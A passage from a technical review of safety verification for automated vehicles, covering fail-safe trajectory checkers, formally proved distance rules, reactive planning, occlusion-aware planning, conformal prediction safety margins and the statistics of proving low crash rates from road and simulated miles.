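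The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used as the benchmark. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua object that illegal and careless driving heavily affects human crash statistics, while an automated vehicle cannot get drunk or send a text message. If 40% of serious crashes involved such behaviour, excluding them without adjusting for the miles those drivers covered would reduce a tenfold improvement to a sixfold one. That would still be impressive, but careful drivers are arguably the right standard for a machine that never gets tired.

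The mileage is also still too small to compare fatal crash rates reliably. At an average of 30 mph, driving 100 million miles takes about 3.3 million hours. The RSS paper estimates that human drivers have one fatal crash per million hours, so they would have about three over that distance. A fleet twice as safe would have one or two, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Illegally passing a school bus or entering a closed lane affects a crash rate only if it leads to a crash. Waymo's vehicles can therefore be much safer than human drivers on average and still break particular rules repeatedly. Regulators have reason to care about rule violations as well as average safety, because rules such as stopping for a school bus prevent rare but very serious accidents.

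Crash rates also reflect everything else that keeps a vehicle safe, including the planner, the sensors, the remote workers and the decision to stay off flooded roads, so they cannot show how much the checker contributes. The companies could estimate this from their own data by recording every trajectory the checker rejects and simulating what would have happened if the vehicle had followed it. They could also review every crash and traffic violation to find out whether the checker had approved the trajectory and, if so, which of its assumptions was wrong.

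## Formal guarantees added to the check

AutoAgent0 and CoSafe both keep a last-resort braking manoeuvre that no component has tested. By contrast, the checker from Christian Pek, Matthias Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich approves a trajectory only if it has already found a proven fallback manoeuvre to go with it.

### Checking against everything others may legally do

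Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe what happens in each planning cycle:

1. The planner proposes an intended trajectory, which usually avoids only the most likely movements of other road users.
2. A prediction program computes each road user's reachable set, counting only movements that obey the traffic rules.
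3. The checker finds the last point on the intended trajectory from which the vehicle could still avoid all these sets.
4. From that point it plans a fallback manoeuvre. The vehicle brakes if that is enough, and otherwise swerves into a neighbouring lane or onto the shoulder. The fallback must stay clear of every reachable set and end in one of the safe states described earlier, such as a standstill behind a stopped vehicle.
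5. If all this succeeds, the vehicle may drive the first part of the intended trajectory, with the new fallback attached to its end. If not, it continues with the trajectory and fallback from the previous cycle.

The vehicle can therefore start on a trajectory that would be unsafe if followed to the end. This largely solves the problem of reachable sets that grow until they block the road, because the vehicle needs only one escape route at any time.

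Pek and Althoff sketch a proof by induction that a safe option always exists. The vehicle starts at a standstill and stays there until the checker verifies a trajectory. After that, whenever the checker fails to verify a new trajectory, the fallback from the last verified one still works, because the checker tested it against every legal movement other road users could make. The argument holds even if the planner proposes nonsense or the checker's calculation fails.

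### One pedestrian

Suppose a car 5 metres long is travelling at 10 m/s. It brakes at 4 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds, so it needs 15.5 metres to stop. A pedestrian stands 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side of the car's path. The checker assumes that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s, the limit in Pek and Althoff's driving tests.

The planner predicts that the pedestrian will wait and proposes continuing at 10 m/s. The rear of the car would pass the pedestrian after 3.5 seconds, but the pedestrian could be in the car's path after 1.5 seconds, so the full trajectory fails the check. However, the car can drive another 14.5 metres and still stop in time. The checker approves 1.45 seconds of driving, followed by braking.

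The checker repeats the test in every cycle as the car gets closer. The last chance comes 15.5 metres before the pedestrian. From there, the car needs 2.05 seconds to get past, and the pedestrian can cover 4.1 metres in that time. The car may pass if the pedestrian has walked away and is now 5 metres from the path, but it has to brake if the pedestrian is still 3 metres away, even if they are standing still.

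Suppose a child 5 metres from the path starts running towards it at 4 m/s just after the checker has let the car pass. The child reaches the path after 1.25 seconds, when a car that has not braked is 3 metres away. The checker would cover this child if it allowed for pedestrian speeds up to 4 m/s, but the car would then have to brake for anyone within 8.2 metres of its path, which includes most people on an ordinary pavement.

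### Tests with a real car

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series at up to 15 m/s, without a collision. In one, they gave the car a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds, weaved, and ignored a foam car in its lane. The checker let the BMW continue for as long as possible, then stopped it just in front of the foam car. In another, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the BMW swerved around a foam pedestrian that the software treated as walking into the lane at 1.5 m/s.

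These experiments show that a real car can follow the fallback trajectories, with sideways accelerations of up to 4.8 m/s². They are much weaker evidence that the assumptions hold. For example, the simulated pedestrian stayed below the 2 m/s limit, and the researchers supplied the movements of the simulated road users directly to the software.

To find out how often the checker would intervene, they recorded human drivers in afternoon traffic on a 17-kilometre route near Munich and ran the check on the recordings. They report the worst of four drives, in which the checker verified 6,056 of 6,157 situations, or 98.4%. The other 101 had these causes:

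| Cause | Failed checks | Was the situation unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Very uncertain data about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Yes |
| Prediction did not include right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| Fallback calculation failed | 14 | No |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | No |

Slightly more than half of the failures were therefore false alarms. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. A rate of 1.6% compares well with SafetyNet, which spent 7.9% of its driving time on fallback trajectories. However, the BMW had a human driver instead of a learned planner, and it had the right of way on most of the route. The lack of right-of-way rules in the prediction would cause more problems on a route with many junctions, at least until engineers added them.

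### Computing time

In the three driving experiments above, the check took between 13 and 26 milliseconds on a desktop-class Intel processor with 64 gigabytes of memory. This time depends heavily on the number of road users nearby. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff deal with this by computing a rough, cautious result first and refining it if time allows. When time is short, the vehicle must use the rough result, which is still safe but rejects more trajectories.

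Cars usually run their most critical software on much slower chips. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025) ran a checker on an 800 MHz automotive processor. It took about 1.1 milliseconds per trajectory, with little variation, but tested only physical limits and a few signs of plausibility. The team left out the check against reachable sets because the processor was not powerful enough. The fallback was also unfinished. The IVEX prototype ran worst-case collision checks on an automotive microcontroller, but only for a straight road. Neither result shows that such a chip could run these checks and plan a verified fallback at a busy junction.

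Moller and colleagues also add a timeout, which most checkers lack. Their checker reports a fault if no valid trajectory arrives within a set time, because a planner that has stopped responding is as dangerous as one that makes mistakes.

### What "never cause accidents" leaves out

Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, claims that vehicles with this safety layer "never cause accidents" as long as others behave legally. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls this property legal safety, which does not depend on the planner. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the same kind of check to a large language model's driving decisions and limits the guarantee to behaviour that fits the "assumed traffic rules and modeling assumptions". Those assumptions exclude several ordinary causes of crashes.

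The most obvious gap is illegal driving. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other drivers follow common-sense rules, which they may not do. The same objection applies to assuming that drivers obey traffic law, as the drivers who passed the school bus in Austin showed. One advantage of Pek and Althoff's method is that an authority can inspect and certify the exact rules and limits.

The checker can drop an assumption for a road user who violates it, but it tested the stored fallback before the violation and only against legal movements. The induction therefore fails when the vehicle most needs its fallback.

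The method can also exclude legal behaviour, because behaviour counts as legal only within the limits the designers set. Running is legal, for example, but a runner exceeds the 2 m/s limit. The tests also limited other vehicles' acceleration to 5 m/s². If this limit covers braking too, it excludes an ordinary emergency stop at 8 m/s². Suppose two cars are travelling at 12.5 m/s, and the one behind plans to brake at 4 m/s² after 0.3 seconds. Under the 5 m/s² limit, the safe gap is 7.7 metres. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 6.8 m/s (25 km/h). The rear car could avoid this by abandoning its planned fallback and braking at 8 m/s² as well, so it helps to plan fallbacks that use only part of the available grip.

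The checker also ignores the car behind in the same lane, because the law requires that driver to keep a safe distance. A fallback that brakes hard enough to cause a rear-end crash would therefore still count as verified.

Finally, Pek and Althoff assume that the vehicle detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the checker may verify a trajectory through them. If the pedestrian did nothing wrong, the crash would be the vehicle's fault even by the legal standard. The lidar detector in Perception Simplex addresses this problem only for stationary obstacles that are close and tall enough.

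### A weaker guarantee in reserve

In the designs so far, the guarantee disappears completely when an assumption fails. Ichiro Hasuo's group at Japan's National Institute of Informatics instead prepares a second, weaker guarantee. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, stack three controllers, each ready to take over from the one before:

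- The ordinary planner drives for as long as the next controller could safely take over.
- A goal-aware controller carries out a prepared manoeuvre that takes the vehicle to a particular place. This extends RSS, whose rules only prevent collisions.
- A collision-avoiding controller brakes according to the usual RSS rule.

In one example, a vehicle has to cross two lanes of traffic and stop at a set point on the hard shoulder. Checkers that can only brake may leave the vehicle standing in a traffic lane, and this manoeuvre addresses that weakness.

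The group writes each guarantee in the form

A : [P] α [Q] : G

If P is true at the start and A remains true throughout, the program α keeps G true throughout and ends with Q true. For pulling over, the group proves two statements of this form about the same system. If the other vehicles keep a constant speed, the ego vehicle keeps a safe distance and ends up stationary at the chosen point. If they change speed, it still keeps a safe distance from the vehicles ahead, but it may not reach the shoulder. The second statement requires the other vehicles to stay between the minimum and maximum legal speeds and not to hit the ego vehicle from behind.

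The handover is the difficult part of the proof. The goal-aware controller must give up control before it is too late to brake, while the vehicle still has its RSS distance both in its own lane and in any lane it is about to enter. The two controllers could also keep handing control back and forth without finishing the manoeuvre. Eberhart and colleagues prevent this by limiting the number of switches or by using timers.

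They tested the design in simulation with a research planner from Mazda. There were no collisions, and the ego vehicle reached the shoulder in every run in which the other vehicles did not brake. They do not report the number of runs, but they describe two in detail. In both, the ego vehicle starts at 14 m/s, the three other vehicles drive at 10 m/s, and one of them, 30 metres ahead, brakes at 3 m/s² while the ego vehicle speeds up to merge.

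In the first run, the other vehicle braked for half a second. The collision-avoiding controller took over and slowed the ego vehicle in its lane, then the goal-aware controller completed the original merge. In the second run, the other vehicle braked for two seconds. This made the original merge unsafe, so the goal-aware controller slowed down and merged behind the neighbouring vehicle instead. The ego vehicle reached its stopping point in both runs, although the proof no longer guaranteed that it would.

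The design takes a lot of work in advance, because engineers have to derive and prove suitable manoeuvres for each type of situation. The stronger guarantee holds only when the other vehicles' acceleration is exactly zero, which is rare in real traffic, so a vehicle would mostly have only the weaker one.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) proved the longitudinal rules of RSS using the theorem prover KeYmaera X. A theorem prover accepts a proof only if every step follows, which removes much of the doubt that Roohi and colleagues raised about the handwritten RSS proofs.

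Their proof rests on a condition that stays true throughout the drive. If the rear car braked at its minimum rate and the front car at its maximum, the rear car would stop no further along the road than the front car. The theorem prover confirmed that no permitted action makes this condition false. As in the handwritten proof, the minimum rate must be lower than the maximum.

Strauss and Mitsch also prove the rule for two cars approaching each other in a single lane, where both have to brake. With the same response time, acceleration and braking as in the earlier example, two cars at 10 m/s need a gap of about 33 metres.

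The RSS distance is also provably the smallest that works. If the gap is any shorter, some permitted behaviour leads to a crash. A better formula therefore cannot make RSS less cautious. To allow a shorter gap, a designer has to assume more about the other car, the road or the ego vehicle's response.

A proof about a mathematical model does not automatically apply to the software in a car. Strauss and Mitsch narrow this gap by proving that a specific controller does only what the model permits, and by translating such controllers into Python with rules that preserve the proof. The translation treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact, but they say other methods can remove this simplification.

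They also generate monitors from the model, which compare what the cars do with what the model allows. In one simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one step too long. The monitor raised the alarm while the proper response would still have prevented the crash. Such a monitor can show engineers when a real drive has left the conditions of the proof, if the measurements are correct.

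Strauss and Mitsch did not prove the sideways rules. They could treat forward and reverse travel separately because a car has to stop before it can reverse. The proof does not extend easily to sideways motion, because a car can drift left and then right without stopping in between. The model also leaves out tyre friction, which would require much harder mathematics, so the machine-checked proof does not correct a wrong assumption about grip.

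### Planning a reaction instead of a path

Even with a perfect proof, a checker that allows for every possible movement by other road users can bring the vehicle to a halt. Da (2022) argues in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* that much of this caution is unnecessary. Suppose the ego vehicle is trying to overtake a slow car on a road with two lanes in its direction. The slow car could stay in its lane or move into the other, so its reachable set soon covers both, and no fixed trajectory gets past. But the slow car cannot block both lanes at once, and a human driver would use whichever lane is free.

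Da, who works at the company QCraft, therefore plans a strategy, which contains a separate trajectory for each way in which the situation could develop. A strategy has to meet two conditions:

- The vehicle must not react before it can know what is happening. If two possible futures are identical for the first 2 seconds and the sensors need 0.1 seconds to register a change, the planned trajectories must be identical for the first 2.1 seconds.
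- Each trajectory must be free of collisions in its own future. It may pass through positions that other cars would occupy in a different future.

The proof is short. At any moment, the vehicle follows a trajectory for a future consistent with everything it has seen. The actual future is one of these consistent futures. By the first condition, the trajectories for all consistent futures are the same up to that moment, so the vehicle has so far followed the trajectory for the actual future. By the second condition, that trajectory has no collision.

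Da compared this approach in simulation with a planner that had to find one trajectory clear of all reachable sets:

| Scenario | Result | One fixed trajectory | Reactive strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a junction | Ego vehicle went first | 11.6% | 35.6% |
| Oncoming car turning left | Ego vehicle went first | 33.8% | 57.4% |
| Overtaking a slow car | Succeeded | 0% | 100% |
| Merging into dense traffic | Collided | 16% | 5% |
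| Merging into dense traffic | Merged before the fourth car passed | 30% | 88% |

The reactive planner had no collisions in the first three scenarios. But the comparison probably overstates the planner's advantage over the Munich method, because Pek and Althoff's vehicle can start an uncertain manoeuvre without a full trajectory that is clear of everything, as long as it still has an escape route.

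Unlike Trautman's robot, a vehicle with such a strategy does not rely on others to make room. The strategy assumes only that the vehicle can see what others are doing and respond in time. This assumption is false if the sensors fail after the vehicle has committed itself. Da accepts that the vehicle would then need a separate fallback that avoids every reachable set without further observations, and that such a fallback may not exist.

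The theorem also requires the list of possible futures to include what really happens. The 5% of merges that ended in a collision show that this requirement matters in practice. Da attributes them to unrealistic or malicious scripted behaviour, such as one car braking while the car right behind it did not, but real drivers also sometimes fail to brake in time. The theorem covers only the planned period. It does not require the vehicle to end in a state where it can remain safe, so a plan can still lead to a collision just after that period unless a designer adds that condition.

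A strategy with one branching point takes up to twice as long to compute as a single trajectory, and further branches add more time. Da considers this acceptable because usually only one other road user matters at a time. Several are more likely to matter at once at a crowded junction.

### Preparing for road users who may be hidden

A vehicle can only react to what its sensors detect. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) cites three collisions involving driverless Waymo vehicles in 2023 and 2024. In each, a larger vehicle hid the other road user: a car behind a city bus, a cyclist behind a delivery truck, and a left-turning vehicle behind an SUV.

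A checker can allow for hidden traffic by assuming that any area it cannot see might contain a road user. It can make this assumption less restrictive by remembering what it has seen. If the space behind a van was empty a second ago, the only road users who could be there now are those who could have reached it within that second.

But the checker examines only the next step, so it may detect the danger late and brake hard. Nyberg and colleagues therefore build the same test into the planner, which assembles its trajectory from short segments and keeps a segment only if it meets two conditions. First, the segment must avoid the visible traffic in the most likely future, in which nobody emerges from a hidden area. Second, the vehicle must have a fallback manoeuvre from the end of the segment that avoids every position that visible or hidden road users could reach. As in Pek and Althoff's method,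 the fallback from the previous cycle remains available if the planner finds nothing better.

Three versions were tested in a simulation of a car approaching the crest of a hill at 14 m/s, with a target speed of 15 m/s. Near the crest, the car could see only 15 metres ahead. With braking at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, it could stop within that distance only if it was travelling at about 11.3 m/s or less. At the target speed, it would still be moving at about 10 m/s when it hit a stationary car 15 metres ahead.

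- The version that ignored hidden traffic kept close to its target speed and could not stop in time.
- The version with a separate checker drove normally for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not there was a car behind the crest. If the road was clear, it accelerated sharply afterwards.
- The new planner slowed down early and smoothly, and could still stop for the hidden car.

The second and third versions were equally able to stop, so the new planner's benefit is a smoother drive, which is also safer for the car behind. The car still needs to slow down, and Graubohm and colleagues' speed limits beside parked vehicles would apply with a smooth planner too.

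The test was also much simpler than the crashes that motivated it. It had a single lane and no oncoming or crossing traffic, while the Waymo collisions happened at or near junctions. Nyberg and colleagues also do not report how long the planner takes. With their settings, it can generate about 16,500 trajectory segments per 0.2-second cycle, although it can discard many before the computationally demanding tests.

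The guarantee still assumes that hidden road users obey the traffic rules and that the vehicle correctly detects everything in its line of sight. Nyberg and colleagues suggest relaxing the second assumption by treating a strip at the edge of the visible area as hidden. The guarantee would then hold only if the strip were wide enough to cover the real perception errors, and engineers can find that width only by measuring those errors.

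## Statistical guarantees added to the check

Conformal prediction is one way to turn measured prediction errors into a safety margin. The margin holds with a chosen probability if new cases resemble those in which the errors were measured. The prediction software does not have to be accurate, and engineers do not need to know how its errors are distributed.

### From past errors to a margin

Suppose a checker relies on forecasts of where pedestrians will be in two seconds. Engineers compare n past forecasts with what the pedestrians really did and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For an error level ε, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

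k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 past cases and an error level of 1%, k is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 1.4 metres, the checker keeps an extra 1.4 metres away from every predicted position.

The proof works by ranking the new case's error together with the errors from the 999 old cases. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. The error exceeds the margin only if it is among the ten largest, and the chance of that is 1%.

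Statisticians call the condition exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their probabilities. Road data often violate it. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025) point out in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* that real driving data are often incomplete and neither independent nor identically distributed. A margin calculated from data on summer afternoons in one suburb is therefore not guaranteed to hold on a winter night in another.

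Low error levels also need a lot of data. For an error level of one in a million, the formula gives an infinite margin unless there are at least 999,999 past cases. If one vehicle met a comparable pedestrian every ten minutes, collecting that many cases would take 19 years of non-stop driving. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles could do it in a week, but the margin would then be the largest error in those cases, which might be so large that the vehicle could hardly move.

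The 1% is also an average over all the data sets engineers might have collected. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a stricter version of the guarantee that applies to the one data set a developer actually has. By their formula, one in every hundred data sets of 999 cases would give a margin with a true error rate of about 1.9% or more. Engineers can allow for this by choosing a slightly larger margin.

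### Certifying the clearance of the chosen trajectory

*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) puts a lower bound on the distance between the ego vehicle and all other road users along the planner's chosen trajectory, whereas most uses of conformal prediction put a margin around each road user. Focusing on the chosen trajectory matters because a planner that picks the candidate with the best predicted clearance tends to pick one whose clearance was overestimated. Measuring errors across all candidates would miss this effect.

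Their method works as follows:

1. It treats each road user as a rectangle and computes a "barrier margin" between it and the ego vehicle. It measures the gap along the ego vehicle's length and across its width, and takes roughly the larger of the two. For two parallel cars with gaps of 7 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways, the margin is about 7 metres, while the true distance is 7.07. The margin is never larger than the true distance.
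2. It calculates the smallest margin over the next four seconds, using predicted movements. One version uses a single forecast. Another samples many possible futures and averages the worst tenth or the worst 30% of the margins.
3. On past drives, it records how far this planned margin exceeded the real one. Each driving session contributes only its worst value, because moments within a session resemble each other.
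4. It ranks these values, picks the k-th smallest as before and deducts it from every new planned margin. If the result is zero or more, it certifies the trajectory.

Chang and Ahmed tested this on recordings from nuPlan, a public set of driving data, with 100 sessions each from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. A conventional planner proposed 15 trajectories for one moment in each session. Half of the 300 sessions set the deduction and the other half tested it:

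| Prediction used | Target error level | Deduction | Distance limit held | Trajectories certified | Certified but overlapped a road user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 10% | 1.43 m | 93.3% | 68.7% | 0.7% |
| Worst tenth of futures | 10% | 0.03 m | 96.7% | 87.3% | 2.0% |
| Single forecast | 5% | 3.66 m | 96.7% | 40.7% | 0.7% |
| Worst tenth of futures | 5% | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 84.0% | 1.3% |

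The limit held at least as often as guaranteed in every row. Better prediction made the method far more useful, because a deduction of 3.66 metres leaves few trajectories in city traffic to certify. The final column shows that in three of the 150 test sessions, the method certified a trajectory that overlapped a recorded road user. These overlaps were not crashes, since recorded traffic cannot react, and three cases are too few to give a precise rate. But a 2% failure rate is well within a 10% error level, and both are too high for any road vehicle to operate with.

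With 150 sessions, the target error level cannot go much lower, because the formula gives an infinite deduction for any level below about 0.7%.

Chang and Ahmed call the guarantee marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all drives in the population, not for each city, type of scene or certified trajectory. It limits how often a trajectory is both certified and unsafe, so in the first row, about one certified trajectory in seven could be unsafe without breaking the 10% guarantee.

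They also claim no guarantee for closed-loop driving, in which the vehicle replans as it goes. They tested a simpler filter, without the calibrated deduction, in 50 closed-loop scenarios. It kept the planner's choice in 93% of 5,409 planning steps and did not change the collision figures. When no candidate had a positive predicted margin, the filter let the planner's choice through because it had no fallback manoeuvre.

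### Easy scenes can hide hard ones

A guarantee that averages over all scenes is weakest in the difficult ones, where a checker matters most. Suppose 95% of scenes are easy and the margin fails in 0.1% of them, while 5% are crowded crossings and the margin fails in 18% of them. The overall error rate is just under 1%, so a guarantee of at most 1% holds. A vehicle used every evening at the crowded crossings outside a football stadium would still exceed its margin in almost one in five scenes there.

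Chang and Ahmed's results by city show a milder version of this. When they calibrated the single-forecast method separately for each city, the deduction was 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh, 0.66 in Boston and 2.70 in Singapore. The pooled deduction of 1.43 metres is therefore larger than Pittsburgh needs and may be too small for Singapore. These figures are rough, since each rests on 50 sessions and a few large errors drove the Singapore result. In Boston, the limit held in only 88% of the test sessions against a target of 90%, but the shortfall is a single session and could easily be chance.

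Engineers can address this by calibrating each type of scene separately, but doing so multiplies the data they need, because an error level of 1% requires at least 99 cases of every type. The vehicle must also recognise the type correctly, as with Koopman and colleagues' small operating domains. The guarantee is still an average within each type, however finely engineers divide the scenes. For example, the type "crowded crossing" can include both a patient queue and a child chasing a ball.

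### The vehicle's own driving changes the data

A new margin changes how the vehicle drives, and other people respond to that change. Suppose engineers collect data with a car that rarely slows for waiting pedestrians, so most of them stay on the kerb. When they add a margin, the car slows earlier, and more pedestrians take this as an invitation to step out. The margin was based on prediction errors recorded when pedestrians were reacting to the car's earlier behaviour, so its guarantee no longer holds. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, since the plan and the right margin depend on each other.

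Binny and Dixit measured the effect in a simulation of vehicles that avoid each other while crossing an open area. With two vehicles, only one of which used a conformal margin, a margin calibrated once was too wide. The other vehicle left it in only 0.3% of cases, against a target of 15%. There were no collisions, but some runs ended in deadlock and only 90.5% succeeded. With three vehicles, all using conformal margins calibrated once, the margins were too narrow. Vehicles left them in 40.4% of cases, four times the target of 10%.

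The proposed solution is to recalibrate repeatedly. The vehicles drive with the current margin, and engineers collect the new errors and move the margin most of the way towards the value calculated from them. They stop when the margin hardly changes. When they also retrained the prediction software each time, the error rate with three vehicles fell to 7.1%, with no collisions and a success rate of 97%.

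The guarantee applies only once the process has settled. The proof that it settles assumes that a small change in one round's margin causes an even smaller change in the next. That assumption evidently did not hold for the version without retraining, whose margins began to drift again in a longer run. The early rounds also use margins that are not yet valid, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a street.

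Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want every round to be safe. They start with a margin wide enough for any plan the vehicle might follow, and then shrink it. After each round of driving, the new margin must be at least

q + β × (change in the plan)

Here q is the ranked error from the latest round, and β limits how far other road users can shift for a given change in the vehicle's plan. In a simulated encounter between a car and a pedestrian with 1,000 runs per round, the margin shrank while the pedestrian stayed inside it in about 90% of runs, the target. This share fell to nearly zero when the researchers calibrated the margins only once, and also in the early rounds when they recalibrated without the β term.

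Those failures are less alarming than they sound. The simulated pedestrian backed away from the car, which the prediction did not account for, so the pedestrian often left the margin by moving out of the car's way. In a second test with small drones, every method avoided all collisions, with or without the β term.

β is hard to find. The method assumes that a slightly different plan produces a slightly different response from other people, but drivers at a junction often react abruptly. A driver who would wait for a car arriving in 3.9 seconds may pull out in front of one arriving in 4.1, and this 0.2-second difference changes the position of the driver's car by several metres. A β large enough to cover such changes would make the margin very large.

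### When traffic or weather changes

Conditions also change for reasons unrelated to the ego vehicle. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) address changes the vehicle can observe, such as denser traffic or poorer visibility. They train a generative model on prediction errors from several conditions. On the road, the vehicle measures the current condition, generates 500 to 1,000 artificial errors to match it, and ranks those instead of old recordings. It then enlarges the margin to allow for differences between artificial and real errors.

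The tests used a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles and covered ten conditions, five of which the generative model had never seen. The target was for both obstacles to stay inside their margins from start to finish in 90% of runs. The method met this target in all ten conditions, with almost no collisions. With margins from a single fixed condition, collisions were frequent when the vehicle planned once and never updated its plan. They were rarer when it replanned at every step, even though the margins still failed. Frequent replanning can apparently make up for a good deal of statistical error.

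Generating the errors increased the time per planning step from about 0.04 seconds to just under 0.5 seconds. The size of the extra allowance must come from data recorded under the new condition or similar ones, so the method cannot prepare a vehicle for entirely new conditions. The vehicle must also be able to measure the condition, so the method cannot account for an unseen patch of ice. Rahaman and colleagues leave for later work the cases where people respond to the vehicle or conditions change several times during a drive.

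The proof, like that of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, also requires that the planner can always find a path that stays outside all the margins. In a dense enough crowd, no such path exists, and the vehicle faces the freezing robot problem again. Conformal prediction adds a margin to the check but does not provide a fallback manoeuvre.

### Small error rates add up

A checker makes many decisions. At ten per second, it makes 36,000 in an hour. With an error level of 1% per decision, it would exceed its margin about 360 times an hour, and with one in a million about once every 28 hours. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one in m decisions is

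1 − (1 − ε)^m

For a 20-minute trip and an error level of one in 10,000, that is 70%.

Real errors are not independent. If the software misjudges a cyclist now, it will probably still be wrong a tenth of a second later. The expected number of errors stays the same, but they cluster into fewer incidents. Scoring a whole drive by its worst moment, as Chang and Ahmed's method allows, avoids this problem within a drive. Their experiment did not test this, because it used only one moment per session.

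The errors then add up across drives instead. At an error level of 1% per trip, a commuter who makes two trips a day would have about seven trips a year on which the margin fails. A fleet making 100,000 trips a day would have 1,000 such trips every day.

Most of these failures would be harmless. The pedestrian may step away from the car, or the vehicle may replan in time, as in Rahaman and colleagues' tests. If only one failure in 1,000 led to a crash, the error level could be 1,000 times higher than the acceptable crash rate. But engineers would need evidence for that ratio too. Without that evidence, setting a margin strict enough to meet Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' target for fatal crashes would take about a billion recorded hours, as much driving as testing the target directly.

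### What event-free miles can show

Engineers can also skip the margins and measure how the whole vehicle performs, including its planner, checker, sensors and brakes. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the RAND Corporation, is the standard reference on how much driving this takes.

Suppose a vehicle has a probability F of failing in any given mile. The probability that it completes n miles without a failure is (1 − F)^n. To show with confidence C that the failure rate is no higher than F, it must therefore drive

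n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

miles without one. For 95% confidence, the top of the fraction is about −3. For small F, the bottom is about −F. So n is about 3/F, and after n miles without an event, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

A drive of 150 miles without a collision, about the length of SafetyNet's road test, would rule out only collision rates above one per 50 miles. With one event in n miles, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n.

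The same 3/n bound applies to conformal prediction at its lowest error level, where the margin is the largest of n past errors. With a million past errors, the average chance that a new error exceeds the margin is about one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the true rate for that particular margin is above three in a million.

Kalra and Paddock used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate the distances needed for different claims, all with 95% confidence:

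- To show that a vehicle is no worse than this rate, it must drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.
- To estimate a similar rate to within 20%, the fleet must drive 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate needs about 96 deaths.
- To have an 80% chance of showing that a vehicle with a death rate 20% below the human one really is better, the fleet must drive 11 billion miles.

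Less serious events need much less driving. For the human rate of reported injuries, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

The first of these distances was out of reach in 2016, when the largest fleet Kalra and Paddock discuss had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo reported 271 million driverless miles in September 2026, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). The mileage argument is therefore somewhat weaker for a large operator, but the billions of miles needed for a finer comparison are still far off.

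The formula also assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that the vehicle doesn't change. Waymo has updated its software many times over those miles, and the latest version has driven only a small part of them. The average also hides how the vehicle performs in hard conditions, just as an average margin does, so a million miles on dry roads provide little evidence that the crash rate on ice is low.

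### Estimating rare crashes in simulation

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need methods besides road tests, including simulation and accelerated testing. Simulated miles cost less than road miles, but ordinary simulation follows the same 3/n rule. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, ran a commercial planner for automated lorries through 2,000 simulations of another vehicle cutting in, with random errors in that vehicle's measured position. The simulations took 26 hours of computing and produced no collisions, which excludes only collision rates above about one in 670 runs.

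They then used two programs that search for harmful errors. The first was adaptive stress testing, the method that Corso and colleagues had used with a pedestrian crossing. After training, it caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, but mostly by repeating one pattern. The second learned to generate varied errors that were more likely to occur, and it caused nine collisions in 300 runs. The lorry could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of them, and the other five were due to planner mistakes.

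Neither percentage is a crash rate, because the programs selected errors to cause crashes. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each run by its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the test. Suppose a dangerous combination occurs in one of a million real encounters and in one of ten test runs. Each such run has a weight of 1/100,000. If 20 of 1,000 runs end in a collision, the estimated crash probability is 20/100,000 divided by 1,000, or one in five million. Ordinary simulation would need about five million runs to produce one collision.

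*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes subset simulation, which splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one encounter in 100 brings two vehicles within 10 metres, one in 100 of those brings them within 2 metres, and one in 100 of those ends in a collision, the probability of a collision is one in a million per encounter. Engineers can estimate the probability of each step with a few thousand runs. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) presents a method that combines this idea with importance sampling. In numerical examples, the method gave accurate results for probabilities down to one in 100,000.

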